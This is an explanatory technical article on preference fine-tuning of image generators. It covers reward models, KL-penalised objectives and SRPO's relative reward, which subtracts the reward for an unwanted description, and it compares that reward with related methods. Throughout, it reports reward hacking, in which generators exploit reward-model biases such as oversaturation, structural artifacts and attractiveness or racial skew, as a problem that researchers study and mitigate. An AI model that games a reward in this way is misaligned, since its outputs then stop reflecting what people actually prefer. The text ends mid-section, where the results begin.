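# Negative reward signals in preference fine-tuning and their relation to classifier-free guidance

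## Preference fine-tuning and the biases of reward models

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust an already trained generative model so that people like its outputs better. For image generators, it usually starts with people comparing images made from the same description. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any new image a number, the reward. Developers then train the generator to make images with a high reward. The images improve at first, but eventually they get worse while the reward keeps rising, because training pushes the generator towards features the reward model overrates, such as strong colour. Researchers call this reward hacking.

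One response is to change the reward by subtracting credit for something unwanted. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a large image generator at Tencent's Hunyuan group, using a method called Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). The way image generators and reward models work determines what this subtraction can do.

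### From noise to an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. During training, developers take a real image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The timestep t sets the proportions of image and noise. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at the maximum, t = T, it is almost pure noise. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the text prompt c and the timestep, and learns to predict the noise by minimising squared error. To make a new image, the sampler draws pure noise x_T, subtracts part of the predicted noise to get x_(T−1), and repeats until it reaches x_0, so the "early" steps are the noisy ones. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 such steps in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

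Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the finished image at any step, (x_t − σ_t ε_θ)/α_t. This estimate is blurry in the early steps and accurate in the late ones. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the early steps settle what kind of picture will appear and the late ones fill in fine detail. Divided by −σ_t, the predicted noise approximates the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The diffusion literature calls this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the score that a reward model gives.

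Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1, where x_0 is the image and x_1 is the noise, and train a network v_θ to predict the velocity x_1 − x_0. To generate an image, they start from noise and solve the ordinary differential equation dx_t = v_θ(x_t, t) dt backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. The path is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model.

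### How a reward model learns from choices

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images for each prompt, and obtained 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. Their reward model r minimises, over all pairs,

−log s( r(x_win, c) − r(x_lose, c) )

where s is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability that a person would pick the first image. Only the difference enters the loss. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and a negative reward does not mean a bad image.

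Many reward models build on CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and captions into one vector space, so that a matching image and caption lie close together. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 human choices to get the reward model HPSv2. Its reward is a dot product:

r(x, c) = f_txt(c) · f_img(x)

up to a constant factor. PickScore, another widely used reward model, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. In this design the prompt picks out a direction in the vector space, and the reward measures how far the image vector reaches along it. Different words give a different direction and leave the image vector as it was. Not every reward model splits so neatly. ImageReward mixes image and text features inside the network before producing a number, and HPSv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained on 1.17 million comparisons, puts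 a full vision-language model in CLIP's place.

Annotators' choices are themselves noisy. Shen and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, where chance would give 50%. The original papers give different figures. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement between annotators, while Wu and colleagues report 65.7% as the accuracy of HPSv2 on ImageReward's test set. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues report that two people agree 78.1% of the time. The 59.7% figure probably goes back to Ma and colleagues, who give HPDv2 an average "convergence" of 59.9%, against 76.5% for their own dataset, but convergence may not be the same as agreement between two people. Annotators therefore seem to agree more often on HPDv2 than Shen and colleagues' SRPO paper suggests.

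Agreement also depends heavily on which images people compare. Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement when people compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 62.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. Fine-tuning compares images from a single generator, which is presumably closer to the second case. Disagreement alone would only add noise, which averages out over many annotators. Bias requires a consistent skew in the data or the network. Shen and colleagues suspect that it comes from coarse rating criteria and training images from outdated generators.

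### Two ways to train on a reward

A reward model is a neural network, so one can compute how each pixel should change to raise the reward. Some methods backpropagate this gradient through the image to update the generator's weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, runs the sampler without gradients up to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image from there, and backpropagates the reward of that prediction. It uses a late step because earlier predictions are too poor to score usefully. In a 40-step run, rewards were uniformly low up to step 15 and differed between good and bad images only from about step 30. Clark and colleagues' DRaFT instead finishes the image and backpropagates through the sampling steps that produced it. Gradients tended to explode when they passed through many steps, and backpropagating through the last step alone was the most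 efficient use of computation. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had found last-step training unstable.

Policy-gradient methods need only the number. They treat each denoising step as a random action, let the generator make several images, and raise the probability of the actions that led to high rewards. The most common version for images is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), borrowed from language models. For a group of images from one prompt, each image i gets an advantage

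A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Flow models follow a deterministic path when sampling, which leaves no randomness for exploration. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) and the similar method DanceGRPO add randomness by replacing the differential equation with a stochastic one that has the same distribution of images at every timestep.

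Policy gradients work with rewards that can't be differentiated, such as an object count, but they are slower than methods that differentiate the reward. Clark and colleagues used such a method to maximise an aesthetic reward more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning had. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a further weakness, specific to GRPO. When a reward model gives nearly the same reward to every image in a group, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies differences that may be pure error.

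### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

Most policy-gradient methods, and some gradient-based ones, charge the generator for drifting away from its starting point. For a fixed prompt, training then looks for the distribution of images p that maximises

E_p[ r(x) ] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here E_p[r(x)] is the average reward of images drawn from p, and p_ref is the distribution of the reference model, usually the generator before fine-tuning. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over images from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

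The optimum has a closed form:

p_opt(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of p_opt into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_opt). The term β log Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p_opt, so p_opt is the optimum. Researchers call p_opt a tilted distribution, meaning the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward.

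If two images are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 1, fine-tuning with β = 1 makes the higher-reward image 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. As β goes to zero, all the probability ends up on the image with the highest reward, and Jena and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training with no penalty. They conclude that reward hacking comes from the objective and not from faults in the reward, while Clark and colleagues attribute it to those faults. The two claims are partly about different problems. A perfect reward would still cause mode collapse, the loss of variety, but the one remaining image would be excellent, whereas errors in the reward can make it a bad one.

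The formula also shows that raising the KL penalty can't weaken the effect of bias without also weakening the effect of quality. If the reward is real quality plus an error, r = q + b, the tilt is exp(q/β) times exp(b/β), so raising β shrinks both exponents by the same factor. Keeping the gain in quality while losing the bias requires removing b from the reward itself.

### What reward hacking looks like

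According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 is already known to favour reddish tones, PickScore purple images, and ImageReward overexposed regions. Citing earlier work by other groups, they add that reward models tend to favour smooth images with little detail. If such a preference appears whatever description the reward model receives, comparing rewards under two descriptions could in principle cancel this shared bias.

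The evidence is broadest for excess colour. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on HPSv2, images became more colourful and less photorealistic. Wang and colleagues saw oversaturation after training FLUX.1-dev on the same reward with Flow-GRPO, so the effect appears with both training methods. Ma and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Over several rounds, they used reward models to pick the best image from each batch, added noise to it and generated again from the result. When they used PickScore, the images were excessively saturated. This points to the reward model as the source, since selection involves no gradient updates to the generator.

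| Reward model | Reported effect on images | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Reddish tones | Shen and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Oversaturated colour, less photorealism | Clark and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| PickScore | Purple images | Shen and colleagues |
| PickScore | Excessive saturation | Ma and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Overexposed regions | Shen and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Unnaturally dark style | Wang and colleagues |

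Checking one reward model against another does not reliably expose the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, its rewards also rose on PickScore (22.42 to 22.62), ImageReward (1.27 to 1.34) and an aesthetic predictor (6.13 to 6.20), none of which was used in training. But the generator got worse at following prompts. Its score on their benchmark fell from 61.30 to 58.77, with the largest loss in style. Adding a CLIP reward to HPSv2 raised the score to 61.81 and reduced the oversaturation without removing it.

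Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, with four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a language model that judges whether image and prompt match, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPSv2 made the images vivid and oversaturated but less accurate about which objects belonged where, while training on the detector or the language model produced plain scenes centred on the object. Under every reward, including the combination, the images had structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

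The reward models were poor at detecting these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one faulty for the same prompt, and measured how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half. HPSv2 scored 53%, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor 42%. ImageReward was the best of the existing models at 68%. A vision-language model that Hong and colleagues prompted specifically to look for artifacts reached 80%, and adding it as an extra reward made images more realistic in every setting they tried.

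The damage also seems to depend on the generator. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, training on HPSv2 alone raised the realism score of the small Janus-Pro model from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered that of the larger one from 0.55 to 0.47. Aesthetic ratings rose for both. Even a flawed reward may improve a weak generator on balance, because such a generator has more room to improve and less realism to lose.

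### Three meanings of "negative"

Work on these problems uses the word "negative" for operations in three different places: the reward, the training loss and the sampler.

A reward can include a subtracted term, such as the reward of an image under a wanted description minus its reward under an unwanted one. Clark and colleagues tried a simple penalty when they fine-tuned a generator to lower an object detector's response to people. Most of the generator's pictures of a farmers' market had people in the background before fine-tuning, but afterwards they showed only vegetables. The penalty changes the generator's weights, and users then sample from it as usual.

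In GRPO, a training image has a negative weight whenever its reward is below its group's average, whether or not the reward contains a subtraction. If three images have rewards of 5, 6 and 7, the one with 5 has a negative weight. If the rewards are −3, −2 and −1, the image with −1 has a positive weight.

A negative prompt describes what the user wants to avoid and requires no training. At each denoising step, the sampler uses a rule called classifier-free guidance to move away from the model's prediction for that description.

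These operations can occur together or separately. GRPO on a subtracted reward uses both a penalty in the reward and negatively weighted samples. ReFL on the same reward uses only the penalty. It pushes every image towards a larger difference between the two rewards and doesn't treat any image as a bad example.

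## A reward that subtracts an unwanted description

If f(x) is the vector of an image x and C is the vector of the prompt, the reward of a CLIP-based model such as HPSv2 is, up to a constant factor,

r(x) = f(x) · C

Shen and colleagues change this reward by putting control words in front of the user's prompt, so that "A girl riding a wolf" might become "Realistic photo. A girl riding a wolf". The text encoder turns the longer description into a new vector C1, which leans towards realism, and the reward becomes f(x) · C1. This doesn't correct the reward model's biases. If HPSv2 gives extra reward to saturated images under the original prompt, it probably does so under the longer one too.

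SRPO therefore computes a second reward for the same image, with control words for something unwanted, such as "CG Render" (a computer-generated picture), again followed by the user's prompt. If C2 is the vector for this second description, the relative reward is

r_rel(x) = f(x) · C1 − f(x) · C2 = f(x) · (C1 − C2)

Both terms come from one reward model and one image. Shen and colleagues also give a version modelled on classifier-free guidance:

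r_k(x) = f(x) · ((1 − k) C2 + k C1)

The reward uses only the unwanted description at k = 0 and only the wanted one at k = 1. When k is above 1, the text vector moves past the wanted description, away from the unwanted one. At k = 2, for example, the vector is 2C1 − C2.

Developers can also scale the two rewards separately, which gives f(x) · (a C1 − b C2). The relative reward has a = b = 1, and the guidance-like reward has a = k and b = k − 1.

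### What cancels and what stays

Suppose the two text vectors have a shared part m and individual parts d1 and d2:

C1 = m + d1
C2 = m + d2

The scaled combination is then

a C1 − b C2 = (a − b) m + a d1 − b d2

so the shared part has weight a − b. In the relative reward this weight is zero, and only the contrast d1 − d2 remains. In the guidance-like reward it is k − (k − 1) = 1, whatever the value of k:

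(1 − k) C2 + k C1 = m + d2 + k (d1 − d2)

Raising k enlarges the contrast without changing the shared part, so a shared bias becomes less important relative to the contrast but never goes away.

An example with three coordinates shows what this means for training. Let the coordinates stand for realism, saturation and match with the user's prompt, and let

C1 = (0.5, 0.4, 0.7)
C2 = (−0.5, 0.4, 0.7)

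Both descriptions share a bias toward saturation, which they reward equally. Their difference is (1, 0, 0), so the relative reward depends only on realism. With k = 2, the guidance-like vector is (1.5, 0.4, 0.7), which triples C1's weight on realism and leaves the other two unchanged.

The subtraction removes both the saturation bias and the match with the prompt from the relative reward. Both descriptions contain the user's prompt, so prompt matching is part of m, just as the bias is. The table gives the rewards of three invented images. The last column uses a different C2, discussed below.

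| Image (realism, saturation, prompt match) | C1 alone | Relative reward | Guidance-like, k = 2 | Relative reward, more saturated C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.40 |
| Same, but oversaturated (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | 1.21 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.30 |
| Slightly more realistic, ignores the prompt (0.6, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

C1 alone ranks the oversaturated image highest. The relative reward does not depend on saturation, but it ranks the image that does not match the prompt highest. The guidance-like reward ranks that image last, but it still gives the oversaturated image the same 0.2 advantage as C1 does.

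A generator trained on the relative reward won't necessarily forget its prompts, since it still receives them as input and follows them reasonably well before fine-tuning. But the reward does little to preserve this ability. Real text encoders also don't add control words to a prompt as a separate vector. "Realistic photo" may change how the encoder represents the wolf, so some information about the prompt probably remains in C1 − C2.

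The saturation bias cancels exactly only when both descriptions are equally tied to saturation. If the unwanted description is more strongly tied to it, as with C2 = (−0.5, 0.6, 0.7), the difference is (1, −0.2, 0) and the relative reward penalises saturation. If C2 had a saturation of only 0.2, the difference would be (1, 0.2, 0) and half of the original bias would remain. With the first C2, the guidance-like reward gives saturation a weight of 0.6 − 0.2k, which is positive at k = 2, zero at k = 3 and negative for larger k.

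Computer-generated pictures are plausibly more colourful than photographs, so "CG Render" may well produce a penalty on saturation. In that case, less saturated images after training would not show that a shared bias had cancelled, because the choice of control words could also have reduced the saturation.

### Vectors of fixed length

CLIP-based reward models usually scale text and image vectors to length 1 before taking the dot product. This changes the example in several ways.

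In the first version, C1 and C2 have the same length, about 0.95, so their shared part still cancels after scaling. The more saturated C2 has a length of about 1.05. Scaling shrinks it and stretches C1, and the difference becomes about (1.00, −0.15, 0.07). Prompt matching now has a small positive weight, although its coordinate was 0.7 in both original vectors, because subtraction cancels only what the two vectors share after scaling.

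Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity q have a difference of length √(2 − 2q). If a long prompt follows short control words, the two descriptions are likely to be similar. At q = 0.95, the difference has length 0.32. Rescaling it to length 1 would multiply every reward for that prompt by about three. The ranking of images would stay the same, but the reward would influence training more, as if the KL penalty were about a third as strong. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect.

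Rescaling the guidance-like vector changes more than the strength of training. At k = 2, it turns (1.5, 0.4, 0.7) into about (0.88, 0.23, 0.41), whereas C1 alone becomes (0.53, 0.42, 0.74). After rescaling, the weight of the shared part is no longer constant, and a larger k increases contrast but weakens prompt matching.

The image vector's fixed length creates a similar trade-off, because if one coordinate grows, others must shrink. The reward is highest when the image vector points in the same direction as the text vector. For the relative reward in the first example, that image vector is (1, 0, 0), which does not match the prompt at all. A real generator may not be able to produce an image with that vector, but the reward still pushes its images toward it.

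### Are the biases of reward models shared?

Shen and colleagues expect biases to cancel because they attribute bias mainly to the image encoder, reasoning that the text encoder passes back no gradient. The text encoder does pass back no gradient, since C is constant during fine-tuning. But the gradient of f(x) · C with respect to the image is JᵀC, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, so C still determines how much each image feature contributes to it.

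Suppose the image encoder is too sensitive to saturation and adds s(x)u to every image vector, where s(x) is the amount of saturation and u is a fixed direction. The error in the plain reward is s(x) u · C. The error in the relative reward is s(x) u · (C1 − C2), which vanishes only if both text vectors have the same dot product with u. The subtraction cancels an error only when it has the same size under both descriptions, so an error in the image encoder can remain and an error that the reward model learned from its annotators can cancel.

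This condition also applies to reward models that don't compute a dot product, such as ImageReward and HPSv3. If the reward is q(x, c) + b(x), where b depends only on the image, b cancels regardless of the network's architecture.

Whether subtraction removes the bias against detailed images depends on how the bias changes the reward, whatever its origin. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to training reward models to match images with text. A rich image contains many things that the prompt doesn't mention, and this lowers its reward. The paper replaces the training objective with one that doesn't penalise extra content. Subtraction would also remove the penalty if it were a fixed deduction under both descriptions. But the penalty may behave more like a multiplier, because unmentioned detail takes up part of the image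 vector's fixed length and so shrinks every other coordinate. If those coordinates shrink by a fifth, a relative reward of 0.5 falls to 0.4, and the detailed image still scores lower than a plainer image that matches the prompt equally well.

Faces provide more direct evidence about shared biases. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) made 16,000 images from 100 face images by editing one of 40 attributes at a time. They scored each with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with reward for HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2 (0.68), and for PickScore (0.64). Its correlation for ImageReward was 0.30. In plain CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, attractiveness was not among the five attributes with the strongest correlations.

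The bias seems to start with people. In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues found that people tended to rank more attractive faces higher, even when both faces were real photographs and the instructions asked about image fidelity. They also found that models aligned with human preferences can override a prompt for an unattractive face. This suggests that much of the bias is independent of the description, as subtraction requires. But we can't tell from a correlation under one caption how much of the bias would be equal under "Realistic photo" and "CG Render".

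In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared many descriptions using sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest under both positive prompts and negative ones such as "dishonest". Subtraction should remove at least part of such a bias. It would remove all of it only if the gaps in reward between groups were the same under both prompts, and they can differ even when the ranking is the same.

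Subtraction would increase the racial bias of VQAScore, a reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows a given text. VQAScore ranked White people highest under positive prompts but significantly lower under negative ones. If one group scores 0.1 higher than another under the wanted description and 0.1 lower under the unwanted one, the relative reward gives it an advantage of 0.2.

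The reward models' gender biases depended strongly on the occupation named in the text. They tended to score male faces higher for mostly male occupations and female faces higher for mostly female ones. SRPO puts the same user prompt in both descriptions, so a gender bias attached to "nurse" would appear in both rewards and could cancel, provided that the control words don't change it. The bias would remain if the unwanted description were fixed and left out the prompt.

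Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested reversing the reward. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted its starting noise, using prompts that didn't mention race. After they raised the HPS reward, a CLIP-based classifier labelled 89.2% of initially non-White images as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward. When they lowered the reward, non-White images tended to stay non-White, and more images of other groups became Black. The gradient of a subtracted reward can thus push against a bias, as SRPO requires. The experiment tested the two directions separately, so it doesn't show that they balance when combined.

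Subtraction also can't make a reward model detect the structural faults that Hong and colleagues found such models miss, because if a duplicated limb changes neither reward, it doesn't change the difference between them.

An older remedy adds a second reward model with the opposite bias, such as one that favours dark images to offset HPSv2.1's preference for saturated ones. Shen and colleagues object that this only adjusts the size of each reward and leads to a compromise. The two models have different image encoders, so their gradients need not point in opposite directions even when their biases look opposite. The relative reward uses the same encoder for both terms, and whatever is equal in them cancels for every image.

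Some reward models, such as aesthetic predictors, take no text input. For these, Shen and colleagues add a little noise to the generated image and subtract the noisy copy's reward from the clean image's reward. They report that this reduced reward hacking even though the noisy image's reward may be inaccurate, and they illustrate the result with sample images. A plausible explanation is that light noise destroys fine detail but leaves overall colour mostly unchanged. A bias towards certain colours would then appear in both rewards and largely cancel out, while the reward for fine detail would remain.

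### Antonyms and the choice of words

Subtracting one description from another predates SRPO. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, used it to measure image quality with CLIP, without training it on people's ratings. A single prompt worked poorly, and they blamed ambiguity. "A rich image", for instance, can mean an image full of content or an image about wealth. Their method, CLIP-IQA, compares the image with two opposite prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If s1 and s2 are the two cosine similarities, the quality score is

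e^(s1) / (e^(s1) + e^(s2)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s1 − s2))

The right-hand side depends only on s1 − s2, so CLIP-IQA ranks images exactly as a relative reward would with "good" and "bad" as the descriptions and no user prompt.

CLIP-IQA's scores had rank correlations of 0.695, 0.612 and 0.738 with human ratings on three collections of photographs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It beat CNNIQA, an early neural network trained on human ratings, on all three, though the best trained models reached 0.924 on the first. CLIP-IQA removes CLIP's positional embedding, which encodes where things are in an image, so that photographs don't have to be resized or cropped. With the embedding left in, the first correlation was only 0.383. CLIP-IQA was also tested on five attributes with pairs such as "Happy photo." and "Sad photo.", and it agreed with people about 80% of the time on which of two images fitted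 a description better.

The results depended heavily on wording. On the first collection, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." gave a correlation of 0.695. Putting the same adjectives in the template "A photo of [text]." reduced it to 0.116, while using "High quality" and "Low quality" in the original template gave 0.537. Subtraction removes what two descriptions share, but the remaining direction may not have the intended meaning.

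A broad pair of words such as "good" and "bad" can also combine several qualities, so a low score for "good" doesn't show whether the image is blurred, noisy or dark. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) therefore uses a separate pair of prompts for each quality, such as "This is a good photo because it is sharp." and "This is a bad photo because it is blurred."

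SRPO also depends on the choice of words. Shen and colleagues found that control words worked better when they were common in the reward model's training data. "Painting", the most frequent word in their count for HPDv2, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" had a weaker effect. Combining a rare word with common ones helped, as in "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting". They acknowledge that the encoder may map some control words to directions that don't match their intended meaning. In the notes to their code, they also warn that the control words were designed for HPSv2.1 and may give worse results with PickScore. These problems motivate attempts to learn the direction from data.

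### Moving along one direction only

CLIP-IQA only scores images, but *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) had already used a difference between descriptions to train a generator. Gal and colleagues started with StyleGAN2, which turns a random code w into an image in a single pass. They wanted to change the subject or style of its images using text alone, for instance from dogs to cats.

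The baseline minimised the CLIP distance between each generated image and the target text, and it consistently failed. The generator learned to add pixel-level disturbances that lowered the distance without producing a convincing image. The objective also did nothing to preserve variety, because producing the single image closest to the text for every latent code would minimise the distance.

Gal and colleagues replaced this with a directional loss. They kept a frozen copy of the original generator and fed both copies the same code. The loss compares the change in the image with the change in the text:

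ΔT = (target text vector) − (source text vector)
ΔI = (vector of the new image) − (vector of the frozen generator's image)
loss = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

The loss is zero when the image has moved exactly in the direction from "dog" to "cat". If the generator produced the same cat for every code, the movements from different dogs to that cat would point in different directions and couldn't all match ΔT. When Gal and colleagues plotted the image vectors, those from the baseline had collapsed into one region, while those from the directional loss remained spread out. The loss alone was not enough for large changes of shape, which needed longer training. That training became unstable unless Gal and colleagues limited which layers could change at each step.

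ΔT is the same kind of vector as SRPO's C1 − C2, but the two methods treat changes in other directions differently. Suppose ΔT points along the realism axis of the earlier example. An image gains 0.3 in relative reward whether it moves by (0.3, 0, 0) or by (0.3, 0, −0.4), even though the second movement loses much of its match with the prompt. In the directional loss, the cosine is 1 for the first movement and 0.6 for the second. Dividing by |ΔI| penalises every change outside the direction of ΔT, which protects the image's other content without including that content in the reward.

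This protection depends on the direction. *HyperDomainNet* (2022) describes earlier work in which using a single example image as the target, rather than a text, made the generator lose variety and produce images too similar to the example. The direction then includes the image's subject and composition as well as its style. With three to five example images, Gal and colleagues averaged the image vectors and subtracted the average vector of 16 images made by the original generator, which should dilute such details.

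Text directions can carry unwanted content too. When Gal and colleagues steered a face generator with the word "doctor", it produced mostly men, and with "nurse" it produced mostly women. Subtracting one description from another keeps the differences between them, which here included the gender bias.

### Keeping part of the plain reward

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots using CLIP's response to rendered images as the reward. Their method can shift this reward gradually from a plain score for a goal description to a contrast with a second description. The goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the second description is a neutral baseline, "a humanoid robot". This baseline describes what every image already shows, whereas SRPO's C2 names something unwanted.

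Let s, g and b be the vectors of the image, the goal and the baseline, all of length 1. The method, goal-baseline regularisation, projects s onto the line through b and g, and mixes the projection with s itself:

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

The strength α runs from 0 to 1. Let u be the direction from b to g, scaled to length 1, and let h = (s − g) · u be the distance between image and goal along that direction. Expanding the square gives

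R = (1 − α)² (s · g) + (1 − (1 − α)²) (1 − ½ h²)

The first term contains the plain CLIP reward, and the second depends only on the image's position along the contrast. At α = 0 the reward is the plain one, and at α = 1 it depends only on that position. At α = 0.5, the plain reward has a weight of 0.25 rather than 0.5. The second term is highest when the image reaches the goal's position and falls if the image goes further, whereas SRPO's difference keeps rising along the contrast.

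Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α gave a better reward than either extreme. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, regularisation made the reward rise more steadily towards the top, provided the scenery looked realistic. For the kneeling robot, regularisation brought the reward closer to human judgements of which images showed kneeling. The effect was larger for small CLIP models than for large ones.

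Regularisation didn't help with the harder tasks. Without it, the robot learned five of eight poses. Rocamonde and colleagues tried α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the other three, which were standing on one leg, crossing the arms and putting the hands on the hips. The results at 0.2 were about the same as at 0, and higher values made them worse. The researchers suggest that regularisation may be less useful for large models, or that its benefits were too small to matter here. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such poses well. If so, the direction from "a humanoid robot" to the goal would carry little reliable information, and a larger α would make the reward depend more on it.

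## Training an image generator on the relative reward

A reward changes a generator only at the denoising steps that receive its gradient. ReFL and DRaFT train on the last steps, which determine colour and texture. HPSv2 and PickScore are biased in how they score these features, and Shen and colleagues argue that training only on late steps makes reward hacking worse. SRPO therefore combines the subtracted reward with Direct-Align, a training procedure that also trains the early steps.

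### Recovering an image from known noise

In each update, the generator first makes an image x_0 from a prompt in the usual way, without tracking gradients. The training code then draws Gaussian noise ε, stores a copy, and mixes the noise into the image to get x_t.

With the stored noise, the code could recover x_0 exactly, as (x_t − σ_t ε)/α_t. But the network would play no part in that calculation and so would learn nothing. Direct-Align lets the network remove a small amount of noise, Δσ, and removes the rest using the stored copy:

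x̂ = (x_t − Δσ ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ) ε) / α_t

The reward model scores x̂, and the gradient flows back through one call of the network. If e = ε_θ − ε is the network's error in predicting the noise, substituting x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε into this formula gives

x̂ = x_0 − (Δσ/α_t) e

ReFL's one-step prediction uses σ_t where Direct-Align uses Δσ. For an image that is 95% noise (σ_t = 0.95, α_t = 0.05), ReFL multiplies the network's error by 19. Direct-Align with Δσ = 0.025 multiplies it by 0.5, so the reward model receives something close to a finished image.

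In the SRPO paper's sample images, Direct-Align recovers the coarse structure within the first 5% of the denoising process, and by 25% its result is almost indistinguishable from the original. One-step predictions still have visible artifacts over much of the process. Some of Direct-Align's accuracy is automatic, though, because the procedure starts from x_0 and mostly removes noise that it added. A smaller Δσ gives a cleaner image but a weaker gradient.

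The code repeats this at several noise levels for the same x_0 and adds up the gradients, using a discount λ(t) to give late timesteps less weight. Each update needs only one generated image, whereas GRPO needs a group. Shen and colleagues saw noticeable changes in FLUX within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for GRPO.

### Turning a reward into a penalty by reversing the step

The simplest way to use the relative reward here would be to score x̂ under both descriptions and subtract. SRPO's main version instead has two branches. One scores the wanted description after a denoising step. The other scores the unwanted description after an inversion step, which adds the network's predicted noise instead of removing it:

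reward branch: r_1( (A − Δσ ε_θ)/α_t )
penalty branch: r_2( (B + Δσ ε_θ)/α_t )

A and B contain only the image and the stored noise, so they stay constant during the update. Training raises both r_1 and r_2.

Raising the reward for an unwanted description acts as a penalty because the sign of ε_θ differs between the branches. Suppose the reward for "CG Render" increases with the brightness of one pixel. In the penalty branch, training can make that pixel brighter by increasing ε_θ there. But the generator subtracts its predicted noise when making a new image, so a larger ε_θ makes the pixel darker. FLUX predicts a velocity instead of noise, but its sampler also subtracts that prediction, so the same argument applies.

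A short calculation shows how closely this matches plain subtraction. Let κ = Δσ/α_t, and let g_1 and g_2 be the gradients of the two rewards at x_0. If the inversion branch adds Δσ of predicted noise and then removes σ_t + Δσ of stored noise, it recovers x_0 + κe, while the reward branch recovers x_0 − κe. For small errors,

r_1(x_0 − κe) + r_2(x_0 + κe) ≈ r_1(x_0) + r_2(x_0) − κ (g_1 − g_2) · e

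Only the last term depends on the network, and plain subtraction produces the same term, so at a single timestep both versions update the network in nearly the same direction.

Plain subtraction and inversion differ in the smaller, second-order terms. Prediction error probably makes the recovered image look noisy or blurred, which lowers its reward under both descriptions. Plain subtraction cancels most of this reduction. Inversion adds the two reductions together, so training also favours a small e, much as ordinary diffusion training on x_0 would.

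Shen and colleagues give a different reason for using inversion. They found that reward hacking occurs mostly at the timesteps that set fine detail, and separate branches let them apply the reward and the penalty at different timesteps.

### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, using prompts from HPDv2. They compared SRPO with ReFL, DanceGRPO, Direct-Align on the plain reward, and DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT that trains on the last step.

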